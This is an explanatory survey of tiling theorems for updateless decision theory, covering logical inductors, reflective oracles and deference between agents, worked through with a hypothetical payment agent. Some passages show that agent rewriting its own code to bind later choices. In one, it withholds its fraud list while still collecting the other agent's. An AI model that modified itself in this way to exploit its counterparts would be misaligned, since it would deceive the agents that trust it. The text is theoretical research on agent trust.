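If the agent names a payment method in advance, a transfer is still worth 10 on average and a cheque 6. If it follows the calculation, it expects ½ × 14 + ½ × 10 = 12. Faith in Argmax holds, and the agent would rather leave the choice open. Similarly, the programmers of Deep Blue could reasonably prefer whatever move the machine chose to any move they could name themselves.

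This example conflicts with Knowledge of Decision Procedure. The average of 10 for a transfer includes the case in which the agent pays by transfer although its calculation returned "cheque". An agent that is certain that it will follow its calculation gives that case zero probability. If such an agent supposes that it pays by transfer, it must also suppose that the calculation returned "transfer", so a transfer is worth 14 and a cheque 10. The agent still expects 12 from its later choice, which is less than the 14 it now expects from a transfer, so Faith in Argmax fails again.

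The same thing happens to any agent whose beliefs obey the ordinary laws of probability. If it is certain to follow its calculation, the value it expects from the later choice is an average of the values of the possible actions, weighted by how likely it is to take each. This average can equal the largest value only if the smaller values have no weight, so the agent must be certain that it will take one of the best actions. It can be unsure only between equally good actions, such as paying from either of two identical accounts. Theorem 3 requires this certainty once the agent supposes that it takes a suitable harmless action now. Another problem is that if the agent gives an action a probability of zero, it has no ordinary conditional expectation for that action, because calculating one would mean dividing by zero.

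In the button problem, Faith in Joint Argmax holds only if the agent is certain that its calculation will return green on the other occasion. An agent that is 90 per cent sure of this expects only $9 from pressing green now, less than the $10 from the best pair.

Demski and colleagues come close to this conclusion. They compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". The agent need not know its future action, but it must estimate the action's value as accurately as if it did, or else overestimate it. For an agent with coherent probabilities, the assumption seems to violate the principle outright. The theorem is consistent with the principle only if the agent's beliefs about "whatever my calculation returns" can differ from its beliefs about particular actions. Computational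 uncertainty might allow that, but the theorem doesn't describe an agent that reasons that way.

A small failure of faith does little harm. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up to the theorem, allows the assumption of faith to fall short by some amount ε. Only step 4 of the chain uses this assumption, and the later steps are equalities, so the agent can prefer a self-modification by at most ε. In the example of the transfer and the cheque, the shortfall is 2, which is exactly what the agent expects to gain by binding itself. Small doubts about Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure add to the error in the same way.

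The follow-up also argues that the agent's average preference for modifying itself shrinks to zero over a long run of similar decisions. In one version, the agent must keep trying every pair of harmless actions, though less and less often, and the average reward from each pair must stay the same. The agent never has to try modifying itself because, by Fine-Grained Fairness, binding itself to c is worth the same as pretending to do so and then doing c. It can therefore learn the value of the modification from the pretence. The argument doesn't help with a decision that the agent faces only once, and a decision to replace itself may well be one.

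### Small modifications and beliefs about beliefs

Demski and colleagues call the restrictions on self-modification "obviously severe". Theorem 3 covers an edit that forces payment of one particular invoice in one situation. It does not cover the edit that began this discussion, deleting the payment agent's approval rule, because that would change the agent's response to every invoice above $10,000. One also cannot cover the deletion by adding up many small edits, because changing several responses together may bring a gain that no single change would. For example, moving half of one's accounts to a new format can be worse than moving all of them or none.

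Demski and colleagues expect that the restriction can be relaxed a good deal, but that some limit will remain for agents that learn. An agent cannot learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is, because at any finite time it has seen only some of the consequences.

They also acknowledge that the proof relies heavily on the agent's ability to reason about itself. K describes what the agent's own expectations favour, and the agent must then form expectations about K. A careless theory of such nested expectations runs into paradox. Using the theory of self-describing probabilities developed by Christiano and others would make the proof more rigorous, but no computer could run the resulting agent.

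### Decisions that correlate with different facts

Before these theorems existed, Demski wrote in an essay that it was only a conjecture that UDT would approve of its own later decisions. A reader replied that the conjecture was probably false. The reader had in mind an updateless agent that treats its own decisions as evidence, as the agent in these theorems does by conditioning on "I do a". Such an agent's decision tomorrow is a different event from its decision today and may correlate with different facts. Today's agent may not want tomorrow's agent to act on correlations that today's decision lacks.

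Suppose that on Tuesday the payment agent will decide whether to share its list of fraudulent suppliers with another firm's agent, which runs the same software and faces the same choice. Sharing lowers an agent's payoff by 1, and receiving the other's list raises it by 4. The two agents will run the same calculation, so each treats its own decision as determining the other's. Sharing then yields 4 − 1 = 3 and withholding yields 0, so both share.

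On Monday, however, only the payment agent can edit its code. The other agent's decision does not correlate with this edit, and the payment agent expects it to share on Tuesday whether or not the edit is made. If the payment agent binds itself to withhold payment, it expects to receive the list and pay nothing, which is worth 4. Leaving its code alone is worth 3. It therefore edits its code, and UDT 1.0 does not tile.

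All the assumptions of Theorem 3 hold here except Fine-Grained Fairness. The edit changes a single response. The agent knows its decision procedure and has worked out that the procedure will return "share". That is the best action on Tuesday, whether considered alone or as half of a pair, and the agent correctly expects 3 from it. Fine-Grained Fairness fails because binding itself to withhold is worth 4, while pretending to bind itself and then freely withholding is worth nothing, since a free decision to withhold would mean that the other agent withholds too. Policy Fairness, on which Theorems 1 and 2 rest, fails for the same reason. If the other agent had the same chance on Monday and the two Monday decisions also matched, binding would be worth nothing and fairness would hold again.

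Demski replied to the reader that tiling results always depend on assumptions, so one should ask when, rather than whether, a decision theory tiles. Demski thought one could rule out the counterexample by assuming that an action has the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that enforces it. Demski called this a big assumption but one in the spirit of fairness, since deciding now and binding oneself earlier are two ways to reach the same policy.

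The reader agreed that this assumption would defeat the counterexample but doubted that it holds in practice. Suppose a person decides whether to program an AI to take some action, and a thousand years later the superintelligence that grew out of it decides whether to do so, using a computer the size of a planet. The person's decision presumably correlates mostly with those of other humans and other evolved species, while the superintelligence's decision correlates mostly with those of other superintelligences. Demski responded that such assumptions serve as sanity checks. It would count as a success if UDT still chose its successor sensibly, given the situation, without them. Demski also thought it quite plausible that UDT needs generalising.

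The "fairness" assumption is stronger than its name suggests. It fails in the example even though nobody inspects the payment agent's code or punishes it for an edit, and the payoffs depend only on what the two agents do. It fails because the edit and the free decision are evidence of different things. The proof needs only half of the assumption, namely that binding oneself to an action is no better than choosing it freely. In the table above, a transfer is worth 10 if the agent forces it in advance and 14 if the agent's calculation selects it. An agent that valued the edit at 10 would not modify itself, since it expects 12 from its later choice. Different correlations can therefore count for or against self-modification, and in the sharing example they count in its favour.

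### Letting the instances communicate

In 2025 Demski presented the theorems at a conference on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University, where Scott Garrabrant suggested improving them by letting instances of a UDT agent communicate. The button problem suggests why this might help. Suppose the agent can leave itself a note recording which button it pressed on the first occasion. On the second occasion, a note recording green is a separate observation, and only pressing green in response earns anything. UDT 1.0 will therefore press green after seeing that note, as long as its prior gives the note some chance of appearing. On the first occasion, an agent that can work this out expects $10 from green and at most $5 from red, so the note lets it coordinate its two choices without forcing either.

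A general theorem was harder to prove. In *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), Demski recounts having a strong early sense that some such proof should work, but starting from an incorrect informal sketch and discarding several formal drafts. Demski also used the work to test how far the AI model Claude 4 could help with the details. Demski considers the resulting follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust* (manuscript dated 16 September 2025), an incremental improvement.

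*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* leaves communication as an open question, since its results assume that predecessor and successor share the same beliefs. If the successor forms its own beliefs, the follow-up suggests that the predecessor might send a specification of which facts the successor must learn to judge accurately, instead of a prediction of what the successor will do. Demski has meanwhile made perfecting decision theory a lower priority. In a mentor profile for MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, Demski describes turning to trust between agents that do update on what they learn, because this is somewhat closer to what happens in the leading AI labs.

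## Extending the theorems to agents with limited computation

Theorem 3 assumes that the payment agent knows its own reasoning and has a prior worth trusting for the rest of its life. An agent with limited computing power starts with neither. A reflective oracle would provide the self-knowledge, but no computer could implement one.

### Agents that consult an oracle

A program can try to predict another program by running it, but if the other program is doing the same, neither ever finishes. A general prediction procedure would also lead to contradiction, because someone could write a program that predicts its own output and then returns the opposite. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid the contradiction by using randomness. Their oracle O takes a machine M, which may itself consult the oracle, and a probability p. If M is sure to halt and return 0 or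 1, then

- O(M, p) = 1 if M returns 1 with probability greater than p,
- O(M, p) = 0 if M returns 1 with probability less than p,
- O(M, p) may be random if the probability is exactly p.

Suppose M queries the oracle about whether M will return 1 with probability greater than ½, then returns the opposite of the answer. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle tosses a fair coin, M returns 1 exactly half the time, which is when the rules allow a random answer. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can satisfy the rules for every such machine. Agents that use it can treat each other as ordinary parts of the environment, and when they play a game, they play a Nash equilibrium.

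Let S be the program that will decide about Tuesday's invoice, returning 1 for paying at once and 0 for holding it. If S makes no random choices, Monday's agent can learn what S will do from a single query, O(S, ½). If S does randomise, each query halves the range in which its probability of paying can lie, so ten queries locate it to within a thousandth. The agent doesn't have to run S in either case. It can easily trust a successor whose behaviour it can predict this way, but the Vingean principle rules out relying on such predictions.

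A theorem from 2016 shows that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the oracle's behaviour. This is the nearest that a computer can come to such an oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to machines with more than two possible outputs. Nobody can tell from the guesses how close they have come, so an agent that has to pay or hold an invoice by Tuesday evening might act on a guess that the program would reverse on Wednesday.

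Work on such idealised agents continues with Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that Self-AIXI's convergence to optimal planning depends on its own policy being among the hypotheses it considers. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to build a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. This advances the theory of agents that reason about themselves, but it does not help an agent that lacks the time to finish its reasoning.

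### A tiling result for logical inductors

A computer can run a logical inductor, though very slowly. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge in *Logical Induction* (2016) that their algorithm wastes resources and does not make decisions. An agent built on it would also need a rule for choosing actions.

Sam Eisenstat, a researcher who has worked with Demski, did this in a tiling result that Diffractor wrote up in 2018. The agent chooses action 0 or action 1 each day, forever. Its utility is a computable, continuous function of the whole infinite sequence of actions, with values between 0 and 1. Continuity here means that a long enough initial run of actions determines the utility to any desired precision. Later actions therefore matter less and less, and comparisons between them would become trivial as their effect on utility approached zero. To prevent this, Eisenstat's proof rescales utility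 each day using a bound on how much the remaining actions can change it.

The betting strategies that constrain an inductor's probabilities also receive a list of the agent's past actions. Without this list, they might not be able to pick out the sentence that describes the agent's actual situation from the countless sentences that describe other histories.

Each day the agent compares two sequences of actions. Both start with its actual past and end with whatever it will choose in future, but one has action 0 today and the other has action 1. It takes the action whose sequence has the higher expected utility.

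Let B be a fixed schedule of actions that a fast program can compute, such as "pay every invoice at once". Let Sₖ be the utility the agent expects today if it follows B for the next k days and then makes its own choices again. The theorem states that for any fixed number of days c, S₀ is at least as great as S_c in the limit, so any advantage the agent sees in following B shrinks to zero as the days go by.

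Like Faith in Argmax, the main assumption concerns the difference between naming an action and describing it. In the limit, the agent must assign the same expected utility to "I act as I do" as to the particular action it takes today. This must hold even if we replace its last few actions with any others, and the two values must approach each other at a rate that a fast program can bound. Given this assumption, the proof runs roughly as follows.

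1. By the assumption, S₀ is about equal to the value of the action that the agent actually takes today, followed by its own later choices.
2. The agent took that action because it looked at least as good as the alternative, so it looks at least as good as B's action. Hence S₀ ≥ S₁ in the limit.
3. Suppose the agent follows B today. By the same reasoning, tomorrow's agent will rate its own choice at least as highly as B's.
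4. A logical inductor's expectation of a quantity agrees in the limit with its expectation of what it will later expect. Today's agent can therefore adopt tomorrow's ranking, which gives S₁ ≥ S₂.
5. Repeating this argument gives S₀ ≥ S₁ ≥ S₂ and so on up to S_c.

Step 3 improves on Theorem 3 in that today's agent does not have to know the value of tomorrow's action as accurately as if it had already chosen that action. It relies on tomorrow's agent to know the value that accurately, and on its own expectations agreeing on average with those of tomorrow's agent.

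But the result is narrow. It compares the agent's choices only with temporary departures from them, and only in the limit, so the agent could still make any finite number of disastrous self-modifications. The number of days c also has to stay fixed. There are 2^c ways to replace c past actions, and the agent's expectations have to settle for each. If c grew with time, new conditions could arrive faster than the old ones settled. Diffractor compares this to swimming to an island that keeps receding. Someone may be sure that a person who kept swimming would arrive, yet stay ashore for fear of giving up at some point.

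The schedule B also cannot react to events or to the inductor's own probabilities, because step 2 requires the agent to work out B's action in advance. The theorem therefore gives the agent a reason not to hand over its decisions to a simple timetable, but no reason for or against handing them to another program as capable as itself, which is the case that matters for successors.

Finally, the environment responds only to actions. The agent can compute the utility of an action it did not take by inserting that action into the utility formula, as if any predictor would have made the same prediction regardless. This makes it a causal agent, so it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The agent can also violate the main assumption. Suppose the environment simulates the agent and penalises whichever of two actions it takes. The agent learns to expect each action half the time and values each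 at ½, but it values "whatever I do" at 0. It then has a reason to become an agent whose actions the environment does not simulate.

Diffractor tried to remove several of these limits in a follow-up, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*. Here the agent chooses an action together with a program to succeed it, and treats its own choice as evidence. In the penalising environment, such an agent values every action at 0, so describing its action and naming it no longer come apart. The argument keeps the assumption that they never do, and adds three more:

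- The environment is fair, so that learning which program chose an action makes no difference to the action's expected value.
- Before choosing, the agent can compute what any rival program would do now. If a rival knows the steps of a dance that the environment rewards, the agent can copy its next step without becoming the rival.
- Once the agent assumes a fact about its next decision, its expectation agrees with the expectation it assigns to its later self under the same assumption.

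If all of these assumptions hold exactly, an agent that maximises expected utility will always choose a successor that does so too. But a logical inductor satisfies the required equalities at best in the limit. Exploration, the practice of occasionally taking an action that looks inferior, creates another problem. The agent needs it to have a sound basis for judging actions it would otherwise never take, but a successor that explores sometimes fails to choose the best action, and the proof then fails. A reader also objected to the assumption about later expectations, pointing out that an inductor never becomes certain of a true sentence that its axioms cannot decide. Diffractor replied that the proof needs the assumption only for facts settled by the next day, but later expressed less confidence in it.

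### A prior that has not had time to think

Neither argument covers updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent judges all its responses by its prior, which is a problem if that prior comes from a logical inductor, whose early beliefs can be almost anything.

This can do harm in counterfactual mugging if Omega replaces its coin with a distant digit of π, with even standing for heads and odd for tails. For an agent that gives probability q to an odd digit, a policy of paying is worth 100q − 10(1 − q) dollars, which is positive when q is greater than 1/11. Early in its run, one logical inductor might assign q = 0.02 and refuse to pay, while another might assign q = 0.98 and pay, and neither would have a good reason for its number.

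Waiting for better beliefs doesn't solve the problem, because an inductor that has run long enough to compute the digit and find it even expects only a loss of $10. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes a compromise in which an inductor that has run for a short time picks a policy for using the conclusions of one that runs for longer. This handles several of the standard problems, but the essay itself describes it as unpromising as a source of the kind of insight a real solution would bring. The short run has to last long enough that the inductor's beliefs are no longer arbitrary, but stop before it has computed the digit.

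Demski and colleagues use another variant of counterfactual mugging to show how an agent should treat a bad prior. The payments stay the same, but Omega's coin is now biased, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely at the outset. Omega lets you watch some demonstration flips before the toss that counts.

In Version A, if the final toss lands tails, Omega considers only whether you would have paid after the flips you actually saw. Let h be your estimate of the chance of heads, given those flips. Paying is then worth

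100(1 − h) − 10h = 100 − 110h

dollars, so you should pay if h is below 10/11 and refuse if it is above. With every bias equally likely beforehand, seeing k heads in n flips gives an estimate of (k + 1)/(n + 2). After eight heads in a row h is 9/10, and paying is worth $1. After nine heads h is exactly 10/11 and it makes no difference. After ten heads h is 11/12, and paying loses about 83 cents on average.

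In Version B, Omega ignores the flips you actually saw. If the final toss lands tails, it pays the $100 with a probability equal to your overall probability of paying across all the demonstrations you might have seen. Suppose you have just seen ten heads. Agreeing to pay now also earns money in tails worlds where the demonstration went differently. Averaged over all the biases, the chance of tails is one half. So for each unit of probability that you see ten heads, agreeing to pay costs 10 × 11/12, or about $9.17, and brings in $50. Paying is the better choice after any run of flips, because the cost can never exceed $10.

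UDT 1.1 gets both versions right. It uses the evidence when Omega does and ignores the evidence when Omega does. To see why, let φ be the sentence "at observation o₁, I do a". The expected utility of φ divides into branches, one for each possible observation o:

E(u | φ) = Σ P(o | φ) · E(u | φ, o).

Suppose that φ has a negligible effect on the probabilities of the observations, and on the expected utility in every branch except o₁. Then the actions differ only in the o₁ term, and the agent chooses as if it had updated on o₁. This holds however small the prior probability of o₁ is, as long as it is not zero, because that probability multiplies the expected utility of every option in the branch by the same factor. The condition fails in Version B, because paying after ten heads raises the value of other branches.

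Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking in this way, acting on better beliefs as they arrive unless it sees a good reason not to. This would protect the agent from a prior that gives the wrong probabilities to branches, but not from one that is wrong about how branches affect each other. For example, if an inductor concluded early in its run that paying one invoice would ruin it in a thousand unrelated situations, it would think it had an excellent reason not to update.

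### Bayesian Logical Induction

An agent needs a set of possible observations to divide expected utility into branches. These are easy to list for a coin flip, but an agent's beliefs can also change through thinking alone, without any new observation. A list of the sentences it knows can't capture this change, because its knowledge also depends on how far it has got in drawing conclusions from them. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's complete list of beliefs as the observation, so a policy assigns an action to each possible belief state.

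UDT then needs a probability for each belief state, but a logical inductor doesn't assign these probabilities. On any day, it assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences. If there are a thousand of them, a sentence that states the inductor's complete beliefs has to mention all thousand with their probabilities. That sentence is far longer than any of the thousand, so it can't be one of them and has no probability.

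In unpublished work, which Demski and colleagues describe in an appendix, Eisenstat proposed a way round this called Bayesian Logical Induction. It starts from a logical inductor whose probabilities on day n, written Qₙ, already obey the basic laws: a tautology has probability 1, and the probabilities of incompatible sentences add. Call a sentence *small* on day n if some betting strategy trades in it on that day, and *large* otherwise. Since nobody bets on the large sentences, one can give them new probabilities without creating any opportunity for profit, and the result is still a logical inductor. (The number of small sentences must grow faster than any polynomial for this to work.)

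The construction uses that freedom to define new probabilities Pₙ. Let B be a possible belief state written out in full, and let B[φ] be the probability it assigns to φ. The construction rounds probabilities so that the number of possible belief states is finite, and the rounding gets finer each day. It then imposes four constraints.

1. If φ is small on day n, Pₙ(φ) is Qₙ(φ) after rounding.
2. If day m is later than day n, then Pₙ(φ | Qₘ = B) = B[φ]. On the supposition that its beliefs on day m will be B, the agent adopts B's probabilities now.
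3. If the agent supposes two belief states, one for each of two future days, it adopts the probabilities of the later one. The same applies to longer lists.
4. Today's probability is the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities: Pₙ₋₁(φ) = Σ Pₙ₋₁(Qₙ = B) · B[φ], summing over the possible belief states B.

Suppose the payment agent gives probability 0.6 to the sentence "this account number passes its checksum", which follows from the digits but takes some work to verify. Tomorrow the agent will have one of two belief states, one giving the sentence 0.9 and the other 0.4. Under Constraint 4, it must give the first belief state a probability of 0.4, because 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6. For every other sentence, today's probability must also equal the average of tomorrow's two probabilities under these same weights. If the two states give another sentence probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7, today's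 probability for it must be 0.5.

When tomorrow comes and the agent's beliefs turn out to be B, its new probability for φ is B[φ]. By constraint 2, that is exactly the probability it gave φ yesterday on the supposition that today's beliefs would be B:

Pₙ₊₁(φ) = Pₙ(φ | Qₙ₊₁ = B).

This is the Bayesian rule for learning that Qₙ₊₁ = B. An ordinary logical inductor revises its probabilities by a process that looks nothing like conditioning on evidence. Here each revision counts as learning one enormous sentence, which can serve as UDT's observation. The underlying inductor must also eventually receive that sentence as a proven fact, although it is too large to affect anything on the day of the revision.

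Eisenstat's constraints are reasonable but not sufficient, because they allow the agent to be certain that its beliefs tomorrow will be the same as today's. The average in constraint 4 then has only one term, and the equation holds trivially. But if the agent's beliefs did change, it would be learning something to which it had given probability zero, and the Bayesian rule is undefined in that case. Its small beliefs would probably disagree with this certainty too, since an inductor learns from experience that its probabilities change. That experience doesn't correct the probabilities of the large sentences, because no betting strategy trades in them.

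Demski and colleagues also suggest a version without rounding. It uses the probability that tomorrow's beliefs fall within a small distance of a given list, replaces the sum with an integral, and lets the distance shrink to zero. They do not show that this version excludes the degenerate solution.

### The conjectured theorem

A UDT agent would need more than sensible probabilities for its future belief states. To choose an action, it has to judge sentences of the form "when my beliefs are B, I do a", which are also large. Most of what it knows about the consequences of its actions is in small sentences, so it needs some way to apply that knowledge to the large ones.

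Demski and colleagues propose two further constraints. *Real-value coherence* requires expectations of quantities to be consistent with one another, so that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. *Universal instantiation*, which Martín Soto suggested, requires the agent to believe each instance of a general claim at least as strongly as the claim itself, even if the instance is large. Suppose the payment agent gives probability 0.95 to "whatever my beliefs are, if I send a payment, the money leaves the account". It must then give at least 0.95 to the same statement about any particular belief state, even one that would take many pages to write down.

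The conjecture is that, with some version of these constraints added to Bayesian Logical Induction, one can define UDT 1.0 for an agent with limited computation and prove that it tiles. Demski and colleagues expect the resulting theorems to be "more realistic (if still woefully unrealistic)". The conjecture is closer to a research plan than to a mathematical statement one could try to prove, because it does not specify the exact form of the constraints or which assumptions of Theorem 3 would remain. Some kind of fairness assumption would surely have to remain. It is also unclear whether the constraints would make the agent treat evidence in the sensible way that the biased coin illustrates.

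Existing results are related to the conjecture but do not settle it. Eisenstat's 2018 theorem covers a causal agent, and his later construction provides a notion of observation but no decision rule. An earlier essay, *a failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors*, described an updateless agent, but its method confused two kinds of ignorance. The agent avoided updating on which logical theory was true, when it needed to avoid updating on the results of computations.

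The most direct attempt was in the summer of 2023, when Soto worked with Demski on a research fellowship. They added rationality conditions to logical induction that were strong enough to define a version of UDT. Demski and colleagues report that it was not a very good version and did not lead to a tiling theorem. *Martín Soto CV* lists the work as a technical report, "Logically Updateless Decision-Making", with Alex Appel as a third author and with a paper to follow.

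Soto became convinced that the obstacle was more than technical. Working out a digit of π helps an agent in any task that depends on the digit, but it also gives the agent a reason to abandon bargains that made sense while the digit was unknown. The agent can't avoid this by learning everything first and then deciding which knowledge to use. If that decision depends on everything it has learned, it has already updated, and if not, the knowledge is wasted. In Soto's view, their framework left open the choice of what to update on, and no theorem would settle it. Diffractor has more hopeful unpublished results, which suggest that good updateless policies may not be very hard to compute in environments where few facts are harmful to learn.

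No proof of the conjecture seems to have appeared since. Demski has returned to logical inductors, but he studies when one inductor should trust another and sets updatelessness aside.

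## Trust as preferring another's judgement to one's own

In the tiling theorems for updateless decision theory, an agent leaves a later choice alone because it has confidence in its own calculation. A predecessor often has a better reason, which is that its successor will know more when the choice comes up. When the payment agent considers on Monday whether to fix Tuesday's payments in advance, it has not seen Tuesday's bank statements. Its successor will have seen them, and may hold beliefs that Monday's agent could not have predicted.

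Philosophers study when to defer to others, meaning when to rely on their beliefs. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proposes that you defer to someone if you would rather have your decisions made using their probabilities than your own. Demski builds on the paper's results and, in a 2026 post, *What comes with cheap math?*, describes an attempt to translate them to logical inductors. In this literature, the *principal* is the agent that may defer, and the *expert* is whatever it may defer to, such as a person, a body of evidence or the payment agent's own successor.

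### Experts who doubt themselves

Let π be the principal's probabilities and P the expert's, whatever they turn out to be. The most natural rule is *Reflection*, which tells the principal to adopt the expert's probabilities on learning them. For any particular set of probabilities ρ and any proposition A,

π(A | P = ρ) = ρ(A).

Reflection fails if the expert is *modest*, meaning that it is not certain that its own probabilities are the expert's. Suppose the payment agent wants to defer to whichever of two fraud models is the better judge, and the first model gives probability 0.8 to being the better one. If the agent learns that the first model is better, Reflection requires it to adopt all of that model's probabilities, including the 0.8. But the laws of probability require the agent to be certain of what it has just learned. A coherent principal therefore cannot satisfy Reflection if it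 gives any chance to the expert's being modest.

The usual repair is *New Reflection*:

π(A | P = ρ) = ρ(A | P = ρ).

Under New Reflection, the principal adopts the probabilities that the expert would have after learning that it is the expert. This is sensible, because the principal has this information and a modest expert lacks it. In the example, both sides of the equation become 1. But New Reflection barely restricts what the expert believes before it learns this, and the expert will make its decisions using those earlier beliefs.

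### A bet in two states

A *probability frame* represents a principal's uncertainty about what an expert believes. It consists of a finite set of possible states of the world and the probabilities the expert would have in each. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applies such frames to people deciding whether to delegate to an AI system, and gives an example with two states, a and b, which the principal thinks are equally likely.

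| True state | Expert's probability of a | Expert's probability of b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.9 |

This expert is modest because in state a, for instance, it gives probability 0.2 to being in state b, where it would have different beliefs.

Someone now has to bet on one of the states, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. The principal expects ½ − ½ = 0 from either bet. In state a, the expert expects 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from betting on a and −0.6 from b, so it bets on a. In state b, it expects −0.8 from betting on a and 0.8 from b, so it bets on b. The expert wins in both states, so delegating the bet is worth 1 to the principal.

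Now swap the two rows, so that the expert's probability for a is only 0.1 when a is true and 0.8 when a is false. This expert always bets on the wrong state, and delegating is worth −1. Yet the principal still satisfies New Reflection. If the principal learned the expert's probabilities, it would know the true state. The expert would also know the true state if it learned its own probabilities, so the two would agree. Dorst and colleagues use a similar case to show that New Reflection allows a principal to "defer" to an anti-expert, whose opinions it knows to be worse than its own.

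### Valuing and total trust

To rule out anti-experts, Dorst and colleagues define deference by the decisions themselves. An option O has a payoff in each state, and a decision problem is a finite set of options. Let S be the result of letting the expert choose, so that in each state S pays whatever the expert's chosen option pays there. The expert uses its own probabilities but the principal's payoffs. The principal *values* the expert if, in every decision problem and for every option O in it,

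E_π(S) ≥ E_π(O).

The principal in the two-state example values the original expert, but not the one with the rows swapped.

An agent that does not value its own future beliefs is also vulnerable to a Dutch book. Suppose the agent will have the swapped beliefs tomorrow. Today, a bookmaker offers it a ticket for 10 cents that pays $2 in state a. At even odds the ticket is worth $1, so the agent buys it. Tomorrow the bookmaker offers a bet that wins $2 in state b and loses $2 in state a. If the state is a, the agent now believes it is probably b, takes the bet, and loses the $2 it won on the ticket. If the state is b, it declines the bet and the ticket pays nothing. Either way it loses 10 cents. Dorst and colleagues prove that a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book of this kind if and only if the agent does not value its future beliefs.

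Checking every possible decision problem is impractical, so they look for an equivalent condition on beliefs. The principal *totally trusts* the expert if

E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

for every quantity X and every threshold t, where E(X) is the expert's estimate of X. If the payment agent totally trusts an auditor and learns that the auditor expects fraud losses of at least $5,000, it will expect losses of at least $5,000 too. Applying the condition to −X gives the same rule for "at most". But learning that the auditor expects exactly $5,000 need not lead the payment agent to expect exactly $5,000, and this is where total trust leaves room for modesty.

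The two-state example satisfies the condition. If a quantity X is greater in state a than in state b, the expert's estimate of X is also higher in a. When only the higher estimate reaches the threshold, the principal learns that the state is a, where X is at least as great as the expert's estimate. When both estimates reach it, the principal learns nothing, but its own estimate weights a and b equally and so exceeds the expert's lower estimate, which puts a weight of only 0.1 on a. The same reasoning works for quantities greater in b.

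Whether the principal should defer also depends on its own beliefs. If it were 95 per cent sure of state a, it would expect to gain 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 from a gamble that wins 1 in state a and loses 9 in state b. The expert would decline that gamble in both states, so the principal would do better to choose for itself.

Total trust covers quantities of every kind, and this is essential. Dorst had conjectured that a condition on the probabilities of propositions, including conditional probabilities, would be enough for valuing, but Husic and Fitelson, two of the paper's authors, found a counterexample computationally.

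| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal's probabilities | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Expert's probabilities in state 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Expert's probabilities in state 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Expert's probabilities in state 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Payoff of a gamble | 29 | −3 | −13 |

The principal satisfies Dorst's earlier condition for every proposition. But the expert always accepts the gamble, because the expert expects to gain 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6 from it, depending on the state. The principal expects to lose 0.26.

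Levinstein and co-authors wrote posts about the paper on the forum LessWrong. One reader liked the trust principle but doubted that there is any fact about who "the expert" is, and asked whether the theory depends on there being one. The reply was that it does not. The theory describes a relation between the principal's probabilities and some unknown set of probabilities, and "expert" is only a label for that unknown set. A predecessor can therefore apply the theory to "whatever my successor will believe" without first deciding whether the successor is an expert.

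### Why the two conditions are equivalent

Dorst and colleagues prove that a principal values an expert exactly when it totally trusts the expert. Herrmann and colleagues make explicit that this assumes the principal and the expert have the same values and choose from the same options.

To show that valuing implies total trust, suppose that total trust fails.

1. For some X and t, the principal expects only r on learning that E(X) ≥ t, where r is less than t.
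2. Offer a choice between X and a fixed payment s. Set s between r and t, and above any estimate of X that the expert might have below t.
3. The expert then takes X whenever its estimate is at least t, and otherwise takes s.
4. The principal expects r from delegating in the first case and s in the second. Since r is less than s, it would do better to take s every time, so valuing fails.

The other direction is less obvious. Suppose that valuing fails, so that E_π(O − S) > 0 for some option O, where O − S is how much better O would do than the expert's choice.

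1. If total trust held, the expert would have to expect O − S to be positive in at least one state that the principal considers possible. Otherwise the principal would follow the expert in expecting it to be zero or less. (A modest expert can expect this even though it always takes the option it thinks best, because it is unsure what "the expert" believes and therefore what S will pay.)
2. Over all the options and all the states that the principal considers possible, find the pair for which the expert's expectation of O − S is highest. Call that option O* and the expectation t, which is positive.
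3. In any of these states where the expert expects O* − S to be at least t, O* must be the expert's favourite option. If it preferred another, that option would give a figure higher than t.
4. The expert therefore chooses O* in all those states, so O* − S is exactly zero there.
5. On learning that the expert expects O* − S to be at least t, the principal expects it to be zero. This violates total trust.

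This version assumes that the expert always has a single favourite option. Dorst and colleagues break ties by adding small bonuses to the options the expert chooses, which makes its choice unique without changing the result.

### Expecting the expert to be more accurate

Whether a principal prefers the expert's decisions because it expects the expert to be closer to the truth depends on how one measures accuracy. A common measure is the squared difference between an estimate and the true value. In the two-state example, the principal assigns probability ½ to state a, so its squared error is 0.25 in either state. The expert's squared error is 0.04 in state a and 0.01 in state b, or 0.025 on average. With the rows swapped, the expert's average rises to 0.725.

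Squared error is *strictly proper*, which means that every agent expects its own estimate to score better than any other estimate it could name, so it has no incentive to report something it doesn't believe. Many other measures are strictly proper too. Dorst and colleagues prove that a principal totally trusts an expert's estimate of a quantity if and only if, on every strictly proper measure, it expects that estimate to be at least as accurate as its own, and equally accurate only if it is certain that the two estimates are the same.

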